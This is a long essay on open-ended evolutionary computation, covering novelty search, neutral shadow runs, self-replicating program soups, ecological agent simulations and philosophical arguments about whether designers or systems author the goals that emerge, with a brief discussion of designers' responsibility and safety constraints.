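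The limit on each niche works as a pass-or-fail test, since an offspring survives if there is room for it. The cap on how many solvers can qualify on one maze is similar, so it may also favour solvers whose offspring behave differently from them. "Inevitable" is too strong a word, because the effect depends on empty niches to colonise. Lehman and Stanley expect no increase in a world where every niche is already full.

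### When no empty niches are left

Novelty search has a similar problem once it has reached every available behaviour. *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) argues that in the long run the search behaves like a uniform random search over behaviours. In a maze divided into 100 squares, the next robot would be equally likely to stop in any square.

This supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because it takes a lot of selection to make behaviours equally likely. A program can only pick a genotype, not the behaviour it produces, and most genotypes may behave alike. Suppose that only one random network in 10,000 makes the robot stop in a certain far corner. A search that draws networks at random needs about 10,000 attempts to reach that corner, while a search that samples the 100 squares uniformly needs about 100. Where the next robot stops is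 a matter of chance in both searches, but the second makes the corner a hundred times more likely, and novelty search regularly shifts the odds in this way.

In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) tested whether drift could produce the same effect. They compared novelty search with random selection and other methods on two tasks, navigating a maze and pushing a ball with a robotic arm. Each method ran 20 times on each task for 1,000 generations, with a population of 100. To measure evolvability, they made 5,000 mutants of each individual and counted how many of 2,500 possible outcomes the mutants reached.

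Random selection left individuals with lower evolvability, whose offspring tended to behave like their parents. Under novelty search, evolvability stayed high long after the population had reached the limits of the behaviour space. Doncieux and colleagues attribute this to the changing set of earlier robots against which the program measures novelty. As robots crowd into one area of the space, novelty there falls and selection favours other areas again, which benefits lineages that can shift quickly between areas. To check this, they restarted the search with random networks and froze the comparison set. Evolvability then stayed low, whereas it recovered when the set kept changing.

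The effect may not hold in every task. Other researchers found that novelty search produced less evolvable individuals than selection for performance did in two-legged walking and in mazes with narrow corridors. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that most mutants in these tasks fall over or crash, so few lines can move from one novel behaviour to another.

### Replaying a run with random survival

The most direct way to measure the effect of selection is to run the same system again without it. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) did this for Echo, John Holland's simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate, and called the second run a neutral shadow. The shadow had the same mutation rate as Echo, and its births and deaths occurred at the same times and in the same numbers, but the program picked the parent for each birth at random.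 A genotype in the shadow could therefore spread or last a long time only by luck.

Bedau and colleagues measured how long each genotype persisted and used the shadow to decide when persistence was too long to be an accident. Echo showed no sign of the unbounded growth in adaptive activity that they found in the fossil record. The comparison is uneven because the history of life has no shadow, so they assumed that any family of organisms that lasted long enough to leave fossils was well adapted.

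Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, used the same idea to study brains. In their simulation, Polyworld, agents with neural networks look for food, attack one another and mate. After each normal run, the researchers started again from the same initial conditions and replayed the recorded times of births and deaths, but chose the parents and the dying agents at random. Unlike Echo's shadow creatures, these agents still moved and saw their surroundings, so the researchers could compare their brains with those in the normal runs. They did ten pairs of runs, with each run lasting about 400 generations.

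The researchers measured the complexity of each brain, meaning how far its parts were both specialised and coordinated. For roughly the first 4,000 of 30,000 time steps, complexity grew faster with natural selection than without it, because the starting agents could not sustain their numbers and had to improve or die out. The selected populations then levelled off, and those whose members survived at random overtook them by about step 7,000. Complexity reached about 0.275 with selection and 0.33 without it.

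In the later part of these runs, selection kept complexity below the level that drift produced. Yaeger and colleagues think that evolution had produced a good enough brain and that most changes to it were harmful. Their statistical threshold was somewhat lenient, since they used the value for a one-sided test to detect differences in both directions. But the later difference lasted from about step 8,000 to the end, so it is unlikely to be a brief chance fluctuation.

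The random runs levelled off too, for a different reason. The genome was a string of bits, and random mutation tends to leave about half of them on. In this encoding, that mixture corresponds to moderately complex brains, so the encoding determined where drift would lead. When the researchers selected directly for complexity, it rose to about 0.9, but the agents just spun around, which would have done little to help them survive.

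### Passive and driven trends

When a shadow run is impossible, as with fossils, biologists use indirect tests. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates one with simulations. The average rises in both passive and driven trends, but the minimum stays near the floor in a passive trend and usually rises in a driven one. Yaeger and colleagues point out that a driven trend could leave the minimum unchanged if large organisms don't compete with small ones, because evolution could then favour greater size in some lines without eliminating the small organisms.

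Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* explains that increases should be more common than decreases in a driven trend and equally common in a passive one. The comparison should leave out lineages near the floor, which have little room to decrease. A third test checks whether the distribution of a subgroup far from the floor is skewed in the same direction as that of the whole group. If it is, the trend is probably driven.

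Gould's explanation sometimes fails such tests. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* tested it by modelling the complexity of backbones in mammals and their extinct relatives as a random walk, but this model fitted the data poorly. The best models had several preferred levels of complexity, with shifts between them, so neither a random walk nor a steady long-term push explained the pattern.

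Agreement between repeated runs is evidence against chance, but it doesn't test for selection as a shadow run does. For example, a thousand lineages above a floor will have almost the same average height in every run, even though nothing selected for that average. The two methods are most useful together, as the next table shows.

| Do repeated runs agree? | Do they differ from their shadows? | Likely explanation |
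|---|---|---|
| No | No | Chance |
| Yes | No | A regular tendency without selection, such as drift away from a floor |
| Yes | Yes | Selection with a repeatable result |
| No | Yes | Selection, with chance deciding between several possible results |

Polyworld fits the last row in one respect. In three of its ten normal runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000. Yaeger and colleagues infer that a new or improved behaviour had appeared and spread in those runs. Whether such a behaviour appeared in time seems to have depended on chance.

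### Which tests minimal criterion systems have had

Chromaria's runs without a test come closest to a neutral shadow. Creatures in those runs lost the ability to plant, so selection must have maintained planting in the runs with a test. Colours were at least as varied without the test, so selection is not needed to explain their variety. The runs without a test were not exact shadows, because they did not copy the timing of births and deaths from the runs with one.

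In the two PINSKY runs without an admission test, the levels became more alike, which suggests that the test did more than let a random walk proceed. In repeated runs of Enhanced POET, the count of novel challenges keeps rising, but this doesn't show how the courses would have changed if their survival had been random.

A shadow of POET would be fairly easy to design. It would admit and retire courses at the same times as the original run, and mutate courses and train walkers in the same way, but it would choose the new courses at random from the 512 offspring. A second version could choose at random from only the offspring that pass the test. Comparing the two versions would show the effect of the test, and comparing the second with the original run would show the effect of the novelty ranking.

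An easier option is to adapt the comparison of ancestors and descendants. Palaeontologists rarely know which fossil descended from which, but a program can record every parent and child, including the children it rejects. If half of all mutated courses are rougher than their parents, but 70 per cent of the admitted ones are, the admission rules favour roughness. If the share is 70 per cent in both groups, mutation explains the trend and the rules add nothing to it. The same comparison would work for mazes, where it would directly test the claim that their complexity rises only through drift.

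### Programs that copy themselves

In most of these systems, the designers' code makes the copies, so removing the designers' test can remove all selection. Other artificial worlds have no built-in reproduction. In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with a population of random programs and let pairs of them run together and alter each other's code. Self-copying programs appeared, even though nobody had written a first replicator or a rule that rewarded copying.

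*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) adds a lenient test to such a world. The simulation starts with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 niches, each with its own mathematical function. In every round, or epoch, the system does the following:

1. It gives each program a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes will change at random.
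2. It tests each program on three inputs. The program passes only if it calculates its niche's function correctly for all of them.
3. It selects programs to interact. A program that passes is selected with probability 1, and one that fails with probability 0.3. In some experiments, programs that take longer to calculate the answer have a lower probability.
4. It pairs each selected program with another, usually a neighbour, joins their code and runs it. The two halves of the result then replace the original programs.

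Failing this test reduces a program's chance of being selected to 30 per cent, whereas failing a strict minimal criterion would reduce it to zero. Even a program that passes spreads only if its own instructions write its code over its partner's, so one that calculates perfectly but can't copy itself will eventually be overwritten.

Programs that could do both emerged consistently over a million epochs. The first successful replicators were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. They filled all 32 bytes and left no room for mathematics, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later, a more compact kind took over that used a single instruction to copy a whole block of memory, which left most of the program free for calculations.

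Cicala and colleagues also ran the system without letting the task influence which programs interact. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the compact replicators still took over, but more slowly. The lenient test sped up the takeover, but this result is strong evidence that it was not the cause. Separate measurements confirmed that compact replicators withstand mutation better, which is the likely cause. When the researchers removed the block-copying instruction and its close relatives from the language, a third kind of replicator took over, using a loop that copied one byte at a time. This happened consistently only with the task. Without it, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

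Removing the test had the opposite effect in Chromaria, where planting disappeared. Chromaria's software kept giving creatures offspring whether or not they could plant. In the random code, a program that stops copying itself leaves no copies. Selection for copying comes from how that world works, so it continues without the designers' test.

The lenient test also had effects that weren't written into its rule. When slow calculation lowered a program's chances, some programs evolved to take fewer steps during the test than during interactions. Populations that worked in isolation on one difficult function consistently failed to solve it. They needed occasional contact with niches that had simpler functions, whose solutions served as stepping stones. In this system, about 5 per cent of pairings drew a partner from the whole population.

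In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) used similar code to study stealing. Each of 16,384 programs receives 24 units of energy per epoch and uses one for every instruction it runs. A special instruction takes energy from the partner, but a fifth of it is lost in the transfer. A program that takes 10 units gains only 8, so stealing gives it more energy immediately but leaves the pair with less.

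Self-copying programs emerged here too, and they rarely stole, even when they were paired at random. No rule penalised theft directly. Jha and colleagues explain that programs that steal from each other run out of energy before they finish copying themselves. In one check, the researchers turned off mutation and added the stealing instruction to a small part of the population. Stealing was less successful when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16. So chance mutations produced the thieves, but the energy rules consistently kept theft rare. The researchers chose those rules, including the loss on each theft, and excluded theft without loss from their study.

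### Large worlds without rewards

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, tested how far such results depend on the size of the world. Their simulated agents, more than 60,000 in the largest experiments, have no reward and no task to pass. They need water, energy and a material called biomass, and can reproduce once they have collected enough. Each offspring inherits a mutated copy of its parent's neural network.

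In one world, a beach, agents wander out of the water early in a run, get lost and die on dry land. Their biomass stays there, so the water gradually loses the biomass its population needs. In a typical run without a compass, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. Agents with a compass could evolve to walk inland, eat the biomass their ancestors had left and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining, and count it as present when the biomass on land falls at least 10 per cent below its peak.

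On a beach 256 squares across, mining emerged in all four populations with a compass, and all of them survived, while all four without one died out. Nobody had rewarded mining, but the agreement between runs makes chance a poor explanation for it. In larger worlds, 512 squares across, agents with a compass learned to mine in all four runs on an island but in only two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest this is because walking straight east or west on an island always leads back to water, while no such simple rule works around a lake. With only four runs of each, the difference could still be due to chance.

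Mining emerged more reliably and extinction was rarer in larger worlds. This may be partly because rare mutations are more likely to appear somewhere in a large population. Suppose a population of 128 has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a useful behaviour in a given period. A population of 32,768 is 256 times as large, and if each group of 128 searches independently, it has a 92 per cent chance of discovering the behaviour in the same time. The discovery then depends much less on luck, although luck still determines which agent makes it.

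## Do the designers of a weak test remain the authors?

Bejjani and colleagues never rewarded mining, but they built the beach, made reproduction depend on biomass and gave some agents a compass. Every population with a compass then learned to mine, so the behaviour may seem to be the researchers' doing. In *Artificial Life and ‘Nature’s Purposes’*, the philosopher Elena Popa (2020) argues more generally that the goals of artificial organisms depend on human goals, so their behaviour works as an extension of human agency.

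### From natural selection to a programmer's criterion

Biologists often explain a trait by what it is good for, as when they say a butterfly has a certain colour pattern because it helps the butterfly avoid predators. Taken literally, this explains the pattern by a later effect, since the butterfly has its pattern before it escapes from anything. The selected-effect theory of functions avoids this problem by defining a trait's function as the past effect for which natural selection favoured traits of that type. The pattern's function is protection because it was selected for protecting the butterfly's ancestors, and nobody had to intend it.

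Popa uses this theory to argue against an assumption she finds in artificial life research, that the autonomy of artificial organisms differs from that of living ones only in degree. By autonomy she means acting to achieve goals, or even setting them, in a particular environment.

1. If the difference is only one of degree, the same type of explanation should work for the behaviour of both.
2. Evolutionary history explains the behaviour of living organisms, but artificial ones have no such history.
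3. So the difference is not only one of degree.

In Popa's account, humans supply the purposes. One of her examples is a 1991 system in which a person picks the most pleasing images of each generation to breed the next. Another is xenobots, small living machines that researchers built from frog cells in 2020. An evolutionary algorithm had designed them for tasks the researchers chose, such as moving about and carrying objects.

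The second premise looks false for many systems in this field. A run of Chromaria includes 350,000 reproductions, which is a history of some kind. Popa anticipates this objection and replies that if a programmer's criterion keeps some virtual creatures and discards others, the survivors are there because they fit the criterion, not because a trait had an effect that helped its type persist.

But both can be true. A robot that hops 6 metres meets a 5-metre minimum because hopping carries it far enough, and its descendants hop because hopping had that effect. Popa herself cites a broader version of the theory, from the philosopher Justin Garson, in which a trait need only have helped itself persist better than some alternative in the population. Garson meant this for biology, but hopping fits the description. Popa's remaining point is that a person chose the minimum, whereas nobody chose that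 predators should eat conspicuous butterflies.

Other theories of function don't depend on ancestry. *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (Holm, 2012) criticises a selection-based account of interests because, on that account, artificial organisms have no interests of their own. It proposes an alternative based on how an organism is organised. Popa chose the selected-effect theory because it keeps the idea of purpose and explains it in natural terms. Her conclusion therefore depends partly on that choice.

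### Cows and intentions

The case against Popa comes from domesticated animals. Cows produce more milk than their calves need, and this helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, because people kept the good milkers. Kingma, in *Functions and Health at the Interface of Biology and Technology*, still treats milk production as a selected-effect function. On this view, people are part of the cow's environment, and their preferences affect which cows reproduce, much as predators affect which butterflies do. Kingma adds that cows could equally be said to have domesticated humans, by putting pressure on them to overcome adults' natural lactose intolerance.

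Popa replies that the two stories differ because people intended to get more milk, while cows had no intention of making people able to digest it. Breeding takes traits that natural selection had already shaped and adapts them to human interests, so an explanation of the result has to mention what people wanted. She thinks the same is true of artificial life.

She is right about the milk, but breeders intend only what they have in mind. Suppose that cows which seek shade give more milk in hot summers. A farmer who keeps the best milkers will end up with a herd that seeks shade, perhaps without noticing. The farmer chose to select for milk but never intended the shade-seeking. The less a criterion specifies, the more of the outcome is unintended in the same way.

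### Three tests of falling specificity

Popa's argument can be tried on criteria that say less and less about the outcome.

| Test | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Walk far | The robot covers ground | How it moves |
| Be solvable by someone | Some current solver can reach the maze's exit | Layout, length and dead ends |
| Persist | Nothing beyond staying in existence | What to seek, avoid and do |

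With "walk far", her conclusion holds. As with POET's walkers, the gaits may be new, but the goal they serve is the designers' own.

The maze test can't explain why one maze is a spiral and another a zigzag, because both pass. Popa could answer that the designers wanted solvable mazes of every shape and got them. We can fairly credit them with the variety but not with each maze, just as a magazine that prints every story with an ending hasn't written the stories. A maze is also a challenge rather than a goal, so the weak test reduces the designers' control over the challenges without changing their authorship of the goal.

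The second premise fails for "persist". The agents on the beach walk inland because ancestors that did so found biomass and reproduced. Popa reserves this type of explanation for living organisms, and it doesn't involve a programmer's preference for mining. She suggests that even artificial organisms able to reproduce might only be equivalent to selectively bred animals. But selective breeding requires a breeder who prefers some animals to others, and "persist" includes no such preference.

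Popa could still point to the research agenda, since people built the beach to study complex behaviour. However, people's purpose in starting something doesn't pass to everything that results from it. Ecoffet and colleagues mention the cane toads that people released in Australia to deal with a particular problem. The toads did nothing about the problem and caused ecological havoc. It would be strange to call this havoc an extension of those people's agency.

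So a criterion that barely constrains an outcome can't, by itself, give its writer authorship of that outcome. But designers also choose the rest of the system, and even "persist" always requires something of agents. Bejjani and colleagues decided that agents need water, energy and biomass, so almost any line of agents that lasts will come to seek all three. Popa's conclusion might therefore still be true because of designers' other decisions.

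### Drawings that nobody specified

Robots that draw provide some evidence about those other decisions. The artist Paul Brown began using computers decades ago, hoping to make work without a personal signature, the subtle features by which experts recognise an artist. In *The Drawbots*, Brown, Bigge and colleagues call that hope naive in retrospect and ask whether evolution could produce such work when design had not. They evolved neural networks to steer wheeled robots that carried a pen, and tried to write fitness functions that would minimise their own influence.

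*Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*, by Bird, Husbands and colleagues, describes one such function. The program scattered small circles of imaginary "food" over part of the floor, and a robot gained a point for each one that its line crossed. Drawing used up energy. The criterion produces a score but doesn't specify the shape of the drawing. The team varied the number of neurons in the network and the way the simulation modelled the motors.

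| Motors in the simulation | 20 neurons | 40 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Loops, and about 30% of the time overlapping curves like orange segments | Curves like orange segments |
| With inertia and momentum | Spirals | Circles of various sizes |

The fitness function had one visible effect. In the best orange-segment drawings, the gap between the curves was just wider than a piece of food, because a robot could score only once for each piece. The rest of the pattern depended heavily on the network and the motors. Apart from the 30 per cent figure, these are descriptions of typical drawings, not counts, but differences this plain are hard to attribute to chance.

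The designers had chosen the networks and the motors, so in one sense they determined the shapes. But they added inertia and momentum because the earlier simulation had left them out, not because they wanted spirals. Their choice helped cause the spirals, but they didn't control the result because they didn't know what the choice would do. If they now picked 20 neurons to get spirals, they would be authoring the spirals, even though the code would be identical. Designers can author an outcome through the encoding only if they know what the encoding will produce, and they often learn this only from a run.

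Designers can more easily know what they are excluding when the proposal mechanism takes instructions in words. OMNI-EPIC's designers, for example, told the language model not to propose mazes. They had less control over what it proposed instead, because its proposals also drew on training text that other people had written.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2011), in *Anonymity and Evolutionary Art*, looks for Brown's contribution to the drawings in the fitness function, which she calls the project's "Achilles' heel". Suppose it favoured only simple features that most people like, such as shininess. Brown would still have decided that these features count, so a human judgement would lie behind the drawings, even if nobody could recognise it as his. An accident of the robots' surroundings might also lead to an entirely new style that Brown neither initiated nor foresaw. Boden thinks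 he might still count as the creative spirit behind those drawings, because the style would last only if he approved it or a fitness function developed under his direction favoured it.

This reason gets weaker as the test does, because approving a drawing expresses very little judgement when almost any drawing would be approved. A visible signature would not settle who the author is either. If two teams ran the same maze test with different encodings, experts might learn to recognise which team a maze came from. But Brown's signature survived decades of efforts to remove it, so a signature can be present without control.

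### Designing the medium

Kai Arulkumaran and Thu Nguyen-Phuoc, the makers of the art project *Minimal criterion artist collective*, claim only that minimal criterion coevolution emphasises the design of the creative medium. This credits them with the medium but not with every image. In *The Affordance is the Message*, Espeseth and Najarro (2026) argue similarly that the affordances of creative media in general, meaning the actions a medium makes possible, strongly influence the works made in it. They offer a vocabulary for describing media rather than an experiment, so the drawing robots are better evidence for the point.

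McCormack, Gifford and Hutchings (2019) give the designers of the process a larger role in computer art. In *Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art*, they write that "the 'Art' is in the construction of process". They would share authorship among the artist, the developers of the algorithms and possibly the people whose work went into the training data. Their main example is *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, which Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500. The Paris collective that made it had relied largely on code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who received neither credit nor money from the sale. Minimal criterion coevolution uses no training data, so only those who designed the medium, devised the algorithm or ran it could share authorship.

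It doesn't follow that these people author each image by default. The maker of a piano doesn't compose the sonatas that people play on it. Someone else composes those, whereas nobody composes the images in a coevolutionary run, but the lack of a composer wouldn't make the piano maker one. An image might have no author, in the sense that nobody controlled how it would look.

The program is another candidate for authorship. McCormack and colleagues suggest that common sense would make it a partial author when it does things its programmer never anticipated. *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018) rejects surprise as too weak a standard. The rule that generates the Mandelbrot set, an intricate mathematical shape, fits into one sentence and produces pictures that astonished people, but nobody calls the rule an artist. That objection seems right, and McCormack and colleagues are themselves cautious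 about current systems, comparing the claim that an AI created an artwork to the claim that a word processor created a letter. Official credit is also weak evidence of authorship. In 1984 the US Copyright Office listed a program called Racter as the author of a book, but not as the claimant of the copyright.

The answer may also differ between kinds of computer art. In *What is generative art?*, Boden and Edmonds raise this question about where the creativity is located. Boden describes computer-generated art as art in which the computer runs by itself, with minimal or no human interference. A run of minimal criterion coevolution fits this description, but the 1991 system does not, because a person chooses in every generation.

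People can also choose among the results after the run. Suppose a run produces 1,024 images under a test that nine in ten candidates would pass, and an artist exhibits one of them. Choosing that image takes 10 bits of information, equal to ten yes-or-no answers, while the test supplied about 0.15 bits. The artist decided which image would be the work, though not how it would look.

### Creativity and control

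How much control designers could have over an open-ended system is unsettled. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the problem with two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists follow their own interests and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they share. The second society seems likely to make much less progress, but the first may also spread better methods of making biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues see a similar tension in open-ended search and don't claim to know whether it can be resolved.

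Ecoffet and colleagues give examples from biology of both success and failure. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and breeders can make foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the introduction of cane toads also failed. One difference is that breeders choose again in each generation, while people who release animals choose once. A designer who writes a weak test and starts the run is more like someone who releases animals. To find out whether designers can do better, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest varying the selection pressures and other settings widely, looking for any that reliably steer the outcome. They also propose training a controller to choose incentives that would lead a system to a fully specified aim.

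Sheth and colleagues conclude from the same tension that open-ended systems need continually updated guidance. Agents and their environments both change, so constraints that worked early in a run may stop working later. PINSKY's designers had to make a similar update when they replaced the game's scoring by hand. Sheth and colleagues also suggest building safety constraints into methods such as minimal criterion coevolution, which would give candidates a second condition to meet.

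A designer who updates the guidance during a run can become an author again. Picking one maze from a million takes about twenty yes-or-no answers, and the designer's decisions can supply them. Together these decisions can specify the result completely, even though each one is weak. This works only if the decisions differ and serve an aim. Checking twenty times that a maze is solvable brings the designer no closer to any particular maze. Steering closely enough to pick the result also removes much of the freedom that made the search open-ended.

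Sheth and colleagues answer several opposing views. One is that cooperation may emerge without constraints from above. The self-copying programs that rarely stole from each other fit this view, though their researchers had chosen energy rules that discouraged theft. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not carry over to long runs with weak constraints. Another view is that open-ended systems are inherently hard to constrain, so safety mechanisms will either fail or destroy the benefits. They reply that they don't want broad limits on development, and that finding risks early can prevent both harm and later overregulation. This addresses the concern about lost benefits better than the concern about failure. If safety mechanisms do fail, designers can't count on regaining control during a run, so the decision to start it or connect it to the world matters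 more.

### Answering for what nobody chose

Foreseeing an outcome, authoring it and answering for it often go together, but not always. The organiser of a lottery foresees that somebody will win but doesn't choose the winner. If Boden is right, Brown could be the author of drawings that he never foresaw. The people behind the killer bees wanted more honey and didn't choose the result, but it is still reasonable to ask them to answer for it, because they put other people at risk.

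Popa connects responsibility to authorship. She argues that because the traits of artificial organisms serve human interests, nobody should overlook those interests when discussing the social consequences. If this were the only ground for responsibility, designers could escape it by weakening the test until the goals were no longer theirs, which can't be right. But designers also start the run, decide what the agents can reach and can usually stop it, so they remain responsible even if they didn't choose the goal.

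They also know in general terms what they are starting. By the definition that Sheth and colleagues adopt, an open-ended system will always go on to produce things that are harder to predict. They define the estimated risk of a future product as the harm an observer expects from it, given what the observer has learned so far:

*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ]

Here *A* is the product, *h*(*A*) is the harm it does, and *M*ₜ is the observer's model of the system at time *t*. Suppose the acceptable limit is 2. A product with an estimated risk of 1 passes, but one that appears a month later might have a risk of 6, so passing the first doesn't show that the second is safe. A designer who knows this can foresee that checks made at the start may not be enough, even without foreseeing the particular harm.

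Sheth and colleagues write that unforeseen outcomes complicate the question of who is responsible, and they call for new legal and institutional frameworks. "The designer" may be several people. In the evolutionary art of Stephen Todd and William Latham, as Interalia Magazine's *Authenticity and Computer Art* describes it, Todd wrote the code and Latham, a sculptor, provided the artistic direction. A system built on a language model adds the people who trained the model. Small early differences can also grow, so nobody may be able to trace a harmful product to one decision. These complications make it hard to say who made which mistake, but they don't make it unclear who ran the system.

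How much a designer must answer for depends on the stakes. A strange maze in a closed simulation harms nobody, and Sheth and colleagues accept freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or science. But when an evolved agent can affect people, a designer whose only criterion was "persist" still has to explain why the run began, what the agent could reach and why nobody stopped it.

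## Does a weak test give the system goals of its own?

Showing that the designers of a weak test didn't control which goal emerged under it doesn't show that the system did, because a goal can have no author. Anyone who claims that the system authored the goal needs separate evidence and has to say which system they mean.

### Which system?

In POET, "the system" could mean a single walker, a walker paired with its course, the whole population of pairs, or the algorithm that runs them.

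The walker has the weakest claim to goals of its own. Its network only controls its motors, so it can't pick, refuse or leave a course. The program makes those decisions, although walkers' scores affect which courses it admits. Chromaria's creatures have a little more control, because they move around before they try to plant and so partly select the ground they have to match. But they can't change the rule that they must match it.

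The pair of walker and course is a poor candidate for a system with its own goals, because transfer can replace the walker while the course stays. The population has a history and a range of abilities, but it does not act as a unit. The algorithm as a whole certainly contains whatever settled the outcome, and Wang and colleagues present POET as an algorithm that conceives both the challenges and their solutions. But it also contains the reward formula and the thresholds that its designers wrote. Treating the whole algorithm as the system therefore makes the claim that it sets its own goals easier to defend but less interesting. The claim is then a bit like saying that a thermostat sets its own temperature because the dial is part of the thermostat.

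Designers also set the boundary around a single agent. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, point out that an evolutionary algorithm needs individuals to select and copy, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand what counts as one. They suggest no longer calling the evolving things "agents", and using evolution to find conditions under which an individual might form by itself. Experimenters would then have to check in each model whether one had formed. Froese and Di Paolo's own trial model didn't meet all the criteria. The self-copying programs that emerged from random code may come closer, since nobody wrote the first replicator, although the researchers did fix the length of every program.

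### Loosening a test and gaining control

Suppose 100 mazes compete for ten places. If only ten pass the test, the test alone determines which survive. If 90 pass and the program picks ten of those at random, the test removes ten mazes and the random draw removes 80. In the second case, the designers have given up most of their control over which mazes survive without anyone else gaining it.

Philosophers have long argued about a similar step in the debate over free will. Libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) hold that a free choice can't be determined by what came before it. Their critics reply that making a choice undetermined doesn't give the person any more control over it.

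Alfred Mele states the problem in terms of luck. In one example, Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game, and a gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob judges that he should keep his word, but at noon he decides to wait. If nothing determined this decision, there is a possible world with the same past and laws of nature in which Bob decides to toss the coin on time. Because his character, reasons and efforts up to noon are the same in both worlds, nothing about Bob explains why he cheats in one and not the other, so the difference looks like luck.

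Derk Pereboom's version is called the disappearing agent. Bob's reasons leave both decisions open. If those reasons are all that Bob contributes, he can't settle which decision he makes, and he disappears from the account at the point where the decision is made.

Robert Kane replies with the case of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane holds that she is trying to do both, and that the conflict between these efforts leaves the outcome undetermined. Whichever effort succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. This is so even though chance plays a part, just as a man who tries to smash a glass table and succeeds has broken it, even if it was partly a matter of chance whether his blow would be hard enough. Critics answer that either result would be hers, but she still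 wouldn't control which one occurs.

The luck objection fits an evolving population quite well. Suppose an experimenter forks a run into two copies with different random seeds, and one copy fills with spiral mazes while the other fills with zigzags. The populations were identical at the fork, so nothing about them explains the difference. They could produce both kinds of maze and the test would pass both, but like Bob, they had nothing else that could settle which kind they produced.

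Kane's reply doesn't apply to a population of mazes, because it requires an effort for chance to complete, as in the glass table example. The businesswoman was already trying to do each of the things she might end up doing, but the mazes aren't trying to become spirals or zigzags.

The analogy fails in other respects. A computer run is determined, since the same seed and program normally give the same result. The difficulty is that nothing in the population controls the seed, whether or not the seed was determined. Evolution also takes much longer than a decision. A mutation may be pure luck, but whether its descendants still exist 500 generations later can depend on what the mutation does. Some results also recur whatever the seed. All four populations with a compass learned to mine on the smaller beach, and luck is a poor explanation for that. But a reliable result doesn't establish control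 either, because water reliably runs downhill without controlling its course.

### What makes a goal a system's own

Roboticists tend to call a machine autonomous if it can do its task without help, while philosophers usually mean that an agent can choose its own goals. A further question is what makes a goal belong to the system that pursues it. One proposal is that a system's goals are its own because it has a body and continually tries to keep that body stable.

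By this standard, moving forward isn't the POET walker's own goal. The walker loses 100 points when it falls, but it starts the next attempt with an undamaged body, so only its score depends on staying upright. The agents on the beach die without water and energy, so finding water is more plausibly a goal of their own. The researchers chose these needs, but a need can belong to someone who had no part in creating it, as people's need for water does.

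Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, define an autonomous system as several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions, which requires more than a body with needs. Each process depends on others in the network and would tend to run down if the network fell apart. A simple example of this dependence is a cycle of chemical reactions in which each reaction produces what another uses. A living cell also builds its own physical boundary.

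To show how not to model autonomy, Di Paolo and Iizuka built a simulated agent that generates its own instructions. Circles and diamonds fall towards the agent, which moves left or right to catch one kind and avoid the other. At first, an outside signal indicates which kind to catch, and the best evolved agents followed it more than 85 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced the signal with a circuit of two artificial neurons. This circuit oscillates until an object comes into view, then settles at a high or a low value depending on where it was in its cycle. The agent now sometimes catches circles and sometimes avoids them, and an observer might well conclude that it sets its own goals.

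Di Paolo and Iizuka reject that conclusion. They argue that the agent would behave just the same if the circuit sat in another room and sent its signal by remote control. Spreading the circuit through the whole network, so that nobody could locate it, wouldn't change this. An agent controlled by one of its own parts is still controlled, as is one that merely reacts to its surroundings. An agent that ignored its surroundings completely would have nothing to determine itself against. They conclude that autonomy depends on how a system is organised and can't be produced by adding a function.

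Their alternative is a robot that can approach either of two kinds of light. Its network has two stable ranges of activity, one for each light. If activity leaves both ranges, the connections between neurons change until it returns to one of them. The robot can keep approaching one light for some time and switch after a disturbance. No single part of the robot contains the preference, because its behaviour helps keep the network stable and the state of the network shapes its behaviour. Di Paolo and Iizuka claim only that this robot is a better way to study the question, not that it is fully autonomous.

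Faldor and colleagues' OMNI-EPIC is much closer to the self-instructing agent. A language model writes its tasks and rewards, but that model could run on a computer in another building, and calling it part of the system doesn't make the goals the robot's own. It's harder to deny that the loop as a whole has goals of its own, because the robot's failures change what the model proposes next, and those proposals change what the robot learns.

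This account also gives a reason to doubt that designers can produce autonomy just by demanding less of a system. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey in which a robot had to find a target it couldn't see from a distance. A light stood next to the target in half the cases and far from it in the other half, so a robot could learn which case it was in and use the light on later trials. When selection counted only how often a robot found the target, the robots evolved fixed habits such as always moving left, which works half the time. They evolved the ability to learn only after the researchers gave extra reward for approaching the light and later withdrew it. Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that more sophisticated behaviour may need more design, but of a different kind, in which the designer sets up the right processes instead of specifying the result.

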